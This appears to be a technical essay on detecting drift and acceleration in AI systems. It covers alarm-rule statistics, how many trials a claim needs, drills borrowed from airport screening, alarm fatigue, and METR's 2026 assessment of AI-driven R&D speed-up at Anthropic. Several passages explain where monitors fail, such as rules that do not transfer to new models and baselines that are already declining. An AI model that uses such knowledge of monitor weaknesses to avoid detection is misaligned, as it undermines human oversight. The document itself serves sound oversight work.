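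A trial that ends without an alarm shows only that the delay is longer than the trial. If the trial ran for at least nine weeks after the planted onset, it counts as a failure. If it stopped at six weeks, the operator should extend it. Leaving the shorter trial out would inflate the success rate, because equally short trials that did produce an alarm would still count.

An alarm before the planted onset is a false alarm, even though a real change follows. Some alarms after the onset are also due to chance. A rule that raises a false alarm every ten weeks on average has about a 59% chance of raising one in any nine-week period, so it would seem to detect most changes within nine weeks even if it responded to none of them.

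### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the operator wants to claim that the monitor finds at least 95% of changes in time. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so 59 successes without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence. The table shows how many trials the operator needs to support different claims while allowing for some failures.

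| Claim: found in time at least | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 29 trials | 46 trials | 61 trials |
| 95% of the time | 59 trials | 93 trials | 124 trials |
| 99% of the time | 299 trials | 473 trials | 628 trials |

A good monitor can fail this test by bad luck. A monitor that detects 99% of changes in time has only a 55% chance of passing 59 trials without a failure. Its chance of passing rises to 76% if the operator runs 93 trials and allows one failure, and to 87% if the operator runs 124 and allows two. The operator has to choose one of these plans beforehand, because adding trials after a failure until the total looks good enough would invalidate the confidence level.

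The trials also have to be independent, so ten weekly readings from one planted decline count as one trial. Fifty-nine repeats of the same decline in the same model support a claim about that combination, but provide little evidence about other declines or models.

### A frozen rule on new models

Şenol's study shows what can happen when an alarm rule is applied to a model it wasn't tuned on. In the main experiment, models tracked something that changed at every turn of a 100-turn conversation, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. A separate program calculated the correct answer at each turn.

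Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) each had 30 conversations. In 12 of the 30, the general difficulty of the questions stayed the same. In the other 18, scheduled planted changes made the questions harder and, in some conversations, later made them easier again.

When the models could see the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions stayed easy. In a second version of the experiment, a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state. On the easy conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 82–86% with the summary, compared with 10–14% with the full history.

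A smaller experiment with 48 maths problems, each revealed over several turns, compared conversations with and without the model's own earlier replies. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

A deployed system usually has no list of correct answers, so Şenol also tested measures that don't need one. These measures barely reflected the drop in accuracy. While GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its logical coherence score, which is based on contradictions between successive reasoning steps, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that starts from a wrong stock figure can still reason from it coherently and give the same wrong answer every time.

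Şenol then developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. These trials used the conversations with correct summaries, so the general collapse did not interfere. A CUSUM rule that monitored average accuracy detected the scheduled change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma.

For Llama, a threshold rule based on logical coherence raised the alarm in 11 of the 18 conversations with a scheduled change (61%) and 6 of the 12 without one (50%), so the alarm gave almost no information about whether anything had changed. For the other model, the rule raised the alarm in 16 of the 18 conversations with a scheduled change and 3 of the 12 without one.

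Part of the problem was that the monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled changes came at turn 34. Şenol then built a CUSUM rule without the long start-up period. It detected 14 of 18 changes in Llama and 15 of 18 in Gemma, but it also raised a false alarm in 3 of Llama's 12 stationary conversations. Because Şenol designed this rule after seeing the earlier results, it would need a new trial.

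The conversations were also too short for a monitor to reliably detect the scheduled changes, which lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points. In simulations that started from 80% accuracy, a monitor of a single conversation had an 80% chance of detecting a change within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 50 points. Combining six conversations reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10.

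On real conversations combined in sixes, CUSUM detected all three patterns of scheduled change in both models. There were only two stationary groups for each model, though, and one of Gemma's set off an alarm. Even Llama's clean record means little. If *n* unchanged groups produce no alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For two groups, that is 78%. Twelve groups would lower it to 22%, and 59 would bring it just under 5%.

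The study used arithmetic tasks and models that are not among the strongest, and its planted changes made the questions harder rather than the models worse. The travel operator therefore can't use the study's detection rates to predict how its own monitor would perform. The rates do show that a monitor's good results on the model used to tune it are weak evidence that it will work on the next model.

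### When the baseline is already declining

With the full history, the models' decline began at the first turn, before the monitor had normal readings for a baseline. The conversations Şenol had planned to use as unchanged examples were collapsing too. In most set-ups, no accuracy cut-off could keep false alarms to 5%. By turn 40, when the monitor could first raise an alarm, accuracy had levelled off near 10%.

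The travel operator could make the same mistake if it set its baseline during the first eight weeks of a decline of half a point a week. The average of those readings would be more than two points below the assistant's original level. The decline would also be counted as noise, raising the estimated standard deviation from 1.14 points to about 1.7. Since the CUSUM threshold is a multiple of the standard deviation, it would be almost 50% too high.

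It is safer to take the baseline from outside the monitored period, for example by running a stored copy of the original version. For a problem that grows during a conversation, the operator can ask the same question in the long conversation and in a new one with only the necessary facts. Şenol recommends such comparisons, as well as monitoring many conversations together. If neither is possible, the operator should at least fit a line to the baseline readings before trusting their average.

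### Drills for the people

Planted changes can also test the people who respond to alarms, and show whether the three weeks the travel operator allows for deciding and responding are realistic.

Airports have the most experience with this kind of test. A system called *threat image projection* adds stored images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of 1–4% of passengers' bags. Security officers press a button when they see a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. Under EU rules, officers who detect too few of the planted images must have more training. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later screener performance improves*, trace its basic principles to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

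Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But officers detected 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images.

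Separating good performers from weak ones with the minimum reliability that psychologists recommend took about 100 planted images per officer. Decisions about an individual's job require more images. Detection rates rose over the four years, and because most officers then scored near the top, the number of images needed roughly doubled. The officers may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images.

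Planted images can also show when attention starts to fail. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, describes a study in which officers with a high workload began to miss more threats after ten minutes.

Only some of this carries over to AI oversight. Airport officers judge each image in seconds and can face hundreds of planted threats in six months. A company that ran four full drills a year would need 25 years to reach 100. If it ran five drills and completed all five on time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Drills are more useful for finding specific faults, such as a decision that needs approval from someone on holiday. A single drill that takes six weeks shows that a three-week allowance is unsafe.

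A useful drill starts with a planted change in a test copy and continues until the earlier version is ready to restore. The people making the decision should not know it is a drill, but someone else must, so they can stop the company from withdrawing a healthy product. After the drill, staff should also check that week's real readings. In the airport study by Buser and colleagues, officers had to examine each bag again after the planted image disappeared. The researchers warn that officers who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system shows no planted threat, so they consider covert tests necessary as well.

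### Do planted changes resemble real ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that a monitor may detect planted changes and still miss real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) measured this problem at airports in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, in which 51 officers rated 600 planted images. About a third of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

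The visible flaws had only a small effect. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested the same images on 83 other officers. They estimated that removing threats that lay at an odd angle to the rest of the bag would raise the share of missed threats from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out uncluttered bags, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide a weapon, had a much larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

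A test of an AI monitor can also be too easy if the planted changes are sudden, large and only on topics that the questions cover. Varying the causes of the changes helps to avoid this. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) damaged a small language model in three ways: training it repeatedly on the same eight examples, setting the learning rate too high, and training it on maths problems at a raised learning rate. A common monitoring method assumes that damage makes a model's internal representations less varied. After training on the repeated examples, the model was 75% worse at predicting new text than a healthy one, but its representations had become more varied. A monitor that looked only for a fall in variety would have rated the most damaged version as the healthiest.

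Wang then tested a monitor that looked for changes in both directions. It detected all three kinds of damage in every trial, within 10 to 60 training steps, but it beat a simple check of the model's predictions in only one of nine trials. It also raised false alarms on healthy runs that Wang had kept out of the calibration, a problem that tests on damaged runs alone would not have revealed.

Replaying past incidents is another partial answer. Zhou and colleagues used a real update in their test on doctors' notes, though they ran the test later. OpenAI could similarly run a new test for flattery on GPT-4o from before and after the April 2025 update. A replay is a fair test only if nobody used that incident to design the monitor. It also covers only changes that people eventually noticed.

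The operator can check its planted changes against these replays. If the monitor takes much longer to detect replayed changes than planted ones of the same size, the planted ones are too easy to detect. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a similar check for the US aviation authority, comparing officers' performance on planted and real threat images.

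Outsiders can make the test harder by choosing the change and its date and keeping both secret until the trial ends. They are less likely to share the operator's assumptions about what could go wrong, but they too can plant only changes they think of. If a fifth of real changes are of a kind the monitor can't detect, it will detect only 76% of all changes in time, even if it detects 95% of the others in time and passed all 59 trials.

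## An example: detecting a speed-up in AI progress

The operator knows when a planted change began, but people can only estimate the onset of a real one afterwards. The speed-up in AI progress during 2024 is one of the best-documented real cases. AI capabilities were already rising, so the onset is the moment the trend became steeper.

### One scale for many tests

Because models soon reach the ceiling of any single test, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines dozens of tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and assumes that the model's score on the test is about

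1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores, here 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests.

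On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Ho and colleagues use a different unit, worth about 24 of these points. They estimate that the best models improved by the equivalent of about 13 points a year from 2023 onwards.

### Finding a doubling in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested whether the index could reveal a sudden acceleration by simulating data that contained one. In the simulation, 600 models appeared on random dates between 2020 and 2030. Their capabilities rose steadily until the start of 2027 and twice as fast afterwards, while 30 tests became harder at a constant pace. The researchers scored each model on a random quarter of the tests and discarded scores near 0% or 100%.

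The detector received only the scores. It used them to estimate the models' capabilities, then fitted a line with one bend to the capabilities of the leading models, estimating the date of the bend as part of the fit. It reported an acceleration if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeded a set threshold.

With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when all the models sped up, 27% faster than when only a quarter of them did. Two to three months is quick, because doubling a rate of 13 points a year adds only about 3.3 points in three months. Epoch's confidence interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is twice that wide.

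Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The trend formula predicts a factor of 8^(2/3) = 4, because detection time grows with the two-thirds power of the noise.

In the simulations, the detector found an eightfold acceleration hardly any faster than a doubling. The same formula predicts that it should take less than a third of the time, because an eightfold acceleration adds seven times as much extra growth. The gaps between model releases may limit how quickly any change can be detected. Some of the quick detections may also have been luck, because the detector often reported an acceleration when there was none.

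In simulations with a constant pace, the detector raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record, probably because it could put the bend wherever the slopes happened to differ. If an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%, even if the detector never missed a doubling. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation, and they call it fairly ad hoc.

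The two-to-three-month figure is therefore the delay of a very sensitive detector under favourable conditions. The exact conditions are also unclear, because the paper's appendix lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times, while the main text reports 2, 4 and 8.

### From suspicion to finding

In practice, recognition took much longer. In March 2025, METR's first paper on time horizons noted a possible speed-up. Time horizons had doubled every seven months over the long term, but since 2024 they seemed to be doubling every three to five months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's later data, only six data points supported the faster rate. The speed-up was therefore only a suspicion at that point, though it now appears to have been correct.

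A better-supported finding came about nine months later. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. It dated a 90% acceleration in that score to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared several possible shapes for the trend.

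| Event | Delay if the onset was April 2024 | Delay if the onset was October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suspicion, March 2025 | 11 months | 5 months |
| End of the data for Epoch's finding, December 2025 | 20 months | 14 months |
| Epoch's comparison of trends, April 2026 | 24 months | 18 months |

The dates are when researchers analysed the data and published. Nobody was running a fixed alarm rule, which might have raised an alarm earlier or not at all. METR published its measure only after the speed-up had begun, and Epoch's index is newer still, so both organisations had to reconstruct the earlier trend.

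The detector from the simulations might have missed the speed-up. Ho and colleagues ran it on real data about a year and a half after the estimated onset and found an acceleration of 1.95 times, just below their threshold of two.

A stricter rule would probably have needed most of a year to detect the speed-up. In Epoch's data, a new model took the record about once every two months after April 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to 16, which widens the gap above the old trend by 1.3 points every two months. If the records scatter around the trend by 1.2 points, as in the simulations, and the overseer accepts one false alarm in ten years, the formula for a ramp gives a delay of about six months. With a scatter of 3 points, the delay is about ten months. Measured from April 2024, METR's suspicion came only slightly later than a careful monitor's alarm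 might have, while Epoch's finding took at least twice as long as that alarm.

The delay matters to anyone who sets a budget from the old trend. In the 14 months from October 2024 to December 2025, a time horizon grows fourfold if it doubles every seven months and elevenfold if it doubles every four. An overseer still using the old rate would have expected systems to handle tasks only about a third as long as those they could actually handle.

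### Eight curves on four measures

Two lines with a bend will almost always fit past data better than one straight line, because they have more freedom. Epoch AI therefore judged each possible trend by how well it predicted data it had not yet been fitted to. The researchers tested eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a finite date. They fitted the curves to the early part of each record, compared the predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more result to the record and repeated the process.

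They applied this to Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

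These three results are not fully independent, because all three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, and Epoch's index and the mathematics index share some mathematics tests. Models are easier to train in these fields because developers can check answers automatically. Progress on tasks without clear right answers may not have accelerated as much.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. This benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so recent training may have helped them less. But Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a bend reliably, so the result is weak evidence against a speed-up on this kind of task.

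Epoch also checked whether more frequent releases were making progress look faster than it was. If developers release three small improvements instead of one large one, a chart shows more records even though capability is growing at the same rate. Epoch filled in a value for each day between releases, and its main conclusions held.

The comparison could not establish the current rate of progress, because several accelerating curves predicted almost equally well. Curves that fit past data similarly can give very different forecasts for next year. The slope of the best-fitting line is therefore not enough to set the fastest plausible rate for a detection budget.

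### When did the speed-up begin?

The estimates of the onset span about six months.

| Measure and data | Estimated onset | Size of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models from 2023 onwards | April 2024 | 1.95 times |
| Ho and colleagues, earlier models included | Mid-2024 | About 1.7 times |
| Epoch's index | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizon, dated by Epoch | October 2024 | 1.4 times |

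The April dates are puzzling if reasoning models caused the speed-up, since OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. One possible explanation is the one-off jump. A line with a bend cannot jump, so the fitting procedure has to start the steeper part early in order to reach the higher scores. If the jump is *J* points and the pace rises from *b* to *c* points a year, the old and new lines cross

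*J* / (*c* − *b*)

years before the jump. With a rise from 8 points a year to 16, a jump of only 3.3 points in September would put the bend in April. The speed-up could also have begun in April for other reasons, such as better training methods, and the data can't easily separate the two.

The earlier pace is uncertain too. In Epoch's data, the best score rose by 16.8 points from December 2021 to December 2023, or 8.4 a year. More than half of that rise came in one step, with GPT-3.5 in March 2022. If we start just after that step, the earlier pace falls to about 4 points a year, and the later acceleration looks twice as large. Fitting a line would make the estimate less sensitive to the starting point, but the line would still rely on the same few models. GPT-4 set a record in March 2023, and no other model in the data beat it for almost a year.

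An overseer in mid-2024 would have struggled to tell a new trend from the end of a lull. The difference became clear only after several more record-setting models had appeared.

### When AI speeds up its own development

The 2024 speed-up probably came from new training methods. Overseers now also need to know whether AI systems are accelerating the research that produces their successors, because each generation could then speed up the development of the next.

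Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for this kind of acceleration at a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about automated research and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion that the company was still on the safe side. A survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. The argument also missed the possibility that research might speed up substantially before it was fully automated. A company that watches mainly for full automation could therefore detect a doubling late.

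METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Outsiders could not judge how quickly that monitoring would detect a change.

Suspicions of a new speed-up grew during 2026. In May, Todd considered whether one had just begun (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) and advised watching Anthropic's own capability index most closely. His best guess was that it contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch's index, and he considered those skills more important for starting a feedback loop.

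In July, Thomas Kwa of METR instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. But if researchers still have to wait for computing power to run experiments, doubling their productivity might not double the pace of progress.

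Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 did not find a sustained doubling. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That lower limit neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out.

### METR's estimate for October 2026

METR staff then examined the question from inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

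METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

The main measurement compared growth in Anthropic's version of the Epoch index before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the later growth rate as 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports how the result varied with the choice of method and models.

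| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae reports that METR also acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check. However, further automation of research could make the estimate too low.

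METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. It had less direct evidence about the cause than about the pace. In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and a gain in individual productivity does not produce an equal gain for the company.

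Whether a model crosses a threshold could depend on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. A criterion that requires a doubling would be met if all acceleration counts, but not if only the part due to AI does.

### A threshold inside the margin of error

METR's interval excludes a constant pace but includes a doubling, so it is good evidence that Anthropic's progress accelerated but poor evidence about whether the speed-up has reached the twofold threshold. With the same relative margin of error, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the lower end of the interval passed 2. If the true speed-up were exactly twofold, more data would narrow the interval around 2 without ever showing whether the threshold had been reached, so an overseer who waits for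 proof of a doubling could wait indefinitely.

The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that began at about the date Epoch gives for the previous speed-up. If both speed-ups were 1.9 times on the same scale, the current pace would be about 3.6 times that of early 2024, but someone who reset the baseline after the first speed-up would see only the second. This is only an illustration, because the indexes and the sets of models differ.

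Outsiders also see the evidence later than the company does. The company's internal models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate, though Thezvi notes that one could argue this from public models alone. The Indian Express reports that three of the internal models finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased when METR published its findings. Even an otherwise perfect outside monitor would have had to wait for their release.

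METR's access did not fully solve this problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret much of it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. The investigation was planned ahead and did not depend on an alarm. McCandlish said that Anthropic had started the work with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

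The same uncertainty affects when Anthropic's models may have crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further after reading METR's assessment of the pace, judging that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR published its review 16 weeks after July 15. At double the earlier pace, those weeks would have brought as much progress as 32 weeks did before.

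## Acting on alarms and on silence

Overseers will often have to act on evidence as uncertain as METR's estimate for Anthropic. They can act sooner if they have already worked out how much time they have and agreed what to do at each level of evidence.

### A complete budget

Suppose the travel operator can accept a loss of up to 10 points. It tests the assistant every week, the readings have a standard deviation of 1.14 points, and the operator needs two weeks to decide and three to restore an earlier version. The table applies the budget inequality, with all figures in weeks, and uses the fitted-line formula for the statistical delay.

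| Stage | 0.5 points a week | 1 point a week | 1 point a week, four readings a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test interval | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Statistical delay | 7.9 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Response | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 13.9 | 11.0 | 8.4 |
| Time until the loss is intolerable | 20 | 10 | 10 |

If the assistant declines by half a point a week, the operator has six weeks to spare. If it declines by a full point a week, it loses about 11 points by the time the earlier version is back in service, so the budget fails. With weekly readings, the budget holds for declines of up to just under 0.9 points a week.

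The statistical delay in the table gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the decline. Raising that chance to 95% would lengthen the delay to 9.3 weeks for the slower decline and to 3.7 weeks for the faster one with four readings a week, and both budgets would still be met.

Taking four readings a week helps this much only if their errors are independent. If the autocorrelation between readings a week apart were 0.5, the total for the faster decline would be 13.2 weeks with weekly readings and 12.3 weeks with four a week, both well over the limit.

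Switching to a CUSUM alarm rule might help without any extra tests. If the system changes by a point a week, the expected CUSUM total passes its threshold about four weeks after onset, including the wait for the next test. The whole process would then take about nine weeks. But CUSUM needs an accurate baseline, and noise could easily delay the alarm by the one week left in the budget.

### Measure more or prepare the response?

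The operator could also keep the earlier version ready to restore, which might cut the response time from three weeks to one. The table compares this with taking more readings.

| Arrangement | Total at 1 point a week | Fastest decline within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly readings, three-week response | 11.0 weeks | 0.9 points a week |
| Four readings a week, three-week response | 8.4 weeks | 1.3 points a week |
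| Weekly readings, one-week response | 9.0 weeks | 1.2 points a week |
| Four readings a week, one-week response | 6.4 weeks | 1.9 points a week |

Preparing the response saves two weeks. Doubling the number of readings saves a week and a half the first time, about a week the second and less than a week the third. An operator that already tests four times a week gains more from preparing the response than from testing eight times a week. When errors persist from one reading to the next, preparation still saves the full two weeks, but four readings a week save less than a week.

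Extra readings save the most time when the loss grows slowly, which is also when the operator has the most time to respond. At 0.1 points a week, taking four readings a week would save about nine weeks, but the operator has 100 weeks before the loss becomes intolerable. At two points a week, the operator has only five weeks, and deciding and responding take all five, so extra readings can't help.

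Developers can also prepare for new capabilities. Shah and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's approach, which is to forecast when a model will reach a danger threshold and prepare safeguards in time. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to commit to developing safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Until a safeguard is designed, nobody knows the response time, so the developer can't check whether that time fits the budget.

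### Graded responses

How much evidence the operator needs depends on the response. Weak evidence can justify an extra test because running one takes few resources, but the operator needs stronger evidence to withdraw a version that customers like.

The table gives one possible plan, based on the CUSUM rule for weekly readings. The false alarm intervals come from a standard approximation. The third column applies if a real decline begins about once every two years and eventually sets off all three alarms.

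| CUSUM total | False alarm interval | Share of alarms that are real | Response | Who decides, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 points | 39 weeks | About 1 in 4 | Take four readings a week | Test engineer, the same day |
| 4.0 points | 200 weeks | About 2 in 3 | Let staff take over bookings, so that the assistant only answers questions | Duty manager, within two days |
| 6.0 points, confirmed by a side-by-side test with the original version | At least 1,300 weeks | More than 9 in 10 | Restore the earlier version | Head of product, within two weeks |

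In the CUSUM example, which uses invented readings, the decline began just after the week 3 test. The low alarm would come in week 7, the middle one in week 8 and the high one in week 9, so the assistant would stop making bookings before the head of product began to consider restoring the earlier version. After the low alarm, the operator should add the average of each week's four readings to the total, because adding each reading separately would make false alarms more frequent.

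Each deadline needs a default action in case no one decides in time. If the head of product hasn't decided after two weeks, the engineer should restore the earlier version. Otherwise, a missed meeting would delay the decision without anyone choosing to accept the extra risk. Many AI companies would first have to decide who has this authority. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0% among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

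Google Cloud describes a similar set of steps for web services. Automatic alerts notify the reliability engineers, who call in the developers if they can't keep the service within its target on their own. If the service uses up its 30-day allowance of errors and nobody has found the cause, the reliability engineers block new releases.

### What false alarms cost

A false alarm takes staff time and may interrupt a product that is working properly. It can also make people slower to respond to the next alarm, an effect known as *alarm fatigue*. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from hospitals.

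Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Specialists checked 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms and judged 89% of them false. Even correct alarms often required no action. Of 168 real episodes of one dangerous rhythm, 93% ended too soon to need treatment.

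In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and measured how quickly the nurses responded to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. In intensive care, the median response time was 1.6 minutes if the patient's monitor had produced fewer than 30 alarms needing no action in the previous two hours, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79 such alarms, and 16 minutes after 80 or more.

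On the general ward, the median response time showed no clear trend, but the slowest quarter of responses took at least 58 minutes after 80 or more such alarms, compared with at least 18 minutes after fewer than 30. The researchers could not adjust for workload or severity of illness, so fatigue may explain only part of the delay.

Repetition seems to matter as well as volume. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners whose software reminded them about recommended care. With each additional reminder per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept one. Their acceptance rate also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over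 time, though it would have if people simply got used to them. The travel operator should therefore update an open alarm instead of sending a new one every Monday.

One monitor that raises a false alarm every 200 weeks is little burden. But a company that tracked seven traits in each of 20 products would have 140 such monitors, and together they would raise a false alarm about every ten days. The company should first set the interval between false alarms for the team that receives them, counting all monitors together, and then work out how strict each monitor has to be.

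A monitor that never raises an alarm is useless, so fewer alarms are not always better. The evidence on hospital alerts is also mixed. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* includes 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 mainly positive and four mixed.

### Alerts at two speeds

Engineers who run web services also have to detect both sudden and slow faults. They often use an *error budget*, which limits the number of failures instead of the time to detection. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the example of a service that must handle 99.9% of requests correctly. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors.

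Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends basing alerts on how fast a service uses up this budget. (An SLO, or service-level objective, is a target such as the 99.9%.) The table gives Google's suggested starting values for a 30-day budget.

| Share of the budget used | Period | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | Call an engineer immediately |
| 5% | 6 hours | Call an engineer immediately |
| 10% | 3 days | Open a ticket for the next working day |

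A single alert would miss some serious faults. If it went off only when a service used 5% of its monthly budget in an hour, a fault that used it slightly more slowly would never trigger the alert but would exhaust the budget in less than a day. An alert for any ten-minute period in which errors exceeded 0.1% could go off too often, as many as 144 times a day on a service that still met its monthly target.

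The travel operator can use the same idea. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions a week, and the operator allows 500 additional bad answers a year. A fast alert goes off at 50 additional bad answers in one week, which is a five-point fall in the score. A slow alert goes off at 100 in 12 weeks. If the score falls by 0.1 points a week, the expected number of additional bad answers reaches the slow alert's threshold in week 14, when about a fifth of the budget is gone. It doesn't reach the fast alert's threshold until week 50, more than four months after the budget runs out.

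Google advises against alerts that require the error rate to stay high for a set time, because a single normal measurement resets the timer. In its example, a service fails completely for five minutes in every ten, and an alert that waits for ten bad minutes in a row never goes off. The travel operator's earlier rule, which waits for a second low reading, has the same weakness if the two readings must be consecutive.

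Google reports from practical experience, not a controlled comparison, that alerts at several speeds work well. These alerts need plenty of data. If a service with a 99.9% target receives only ten requests an hour, one failed request uses up 14% of its monthly error budget. Engineers can add artificial requests, but Google warns that these can hide a fault that affects only real users. Monday's test questions can also hide such a fault.

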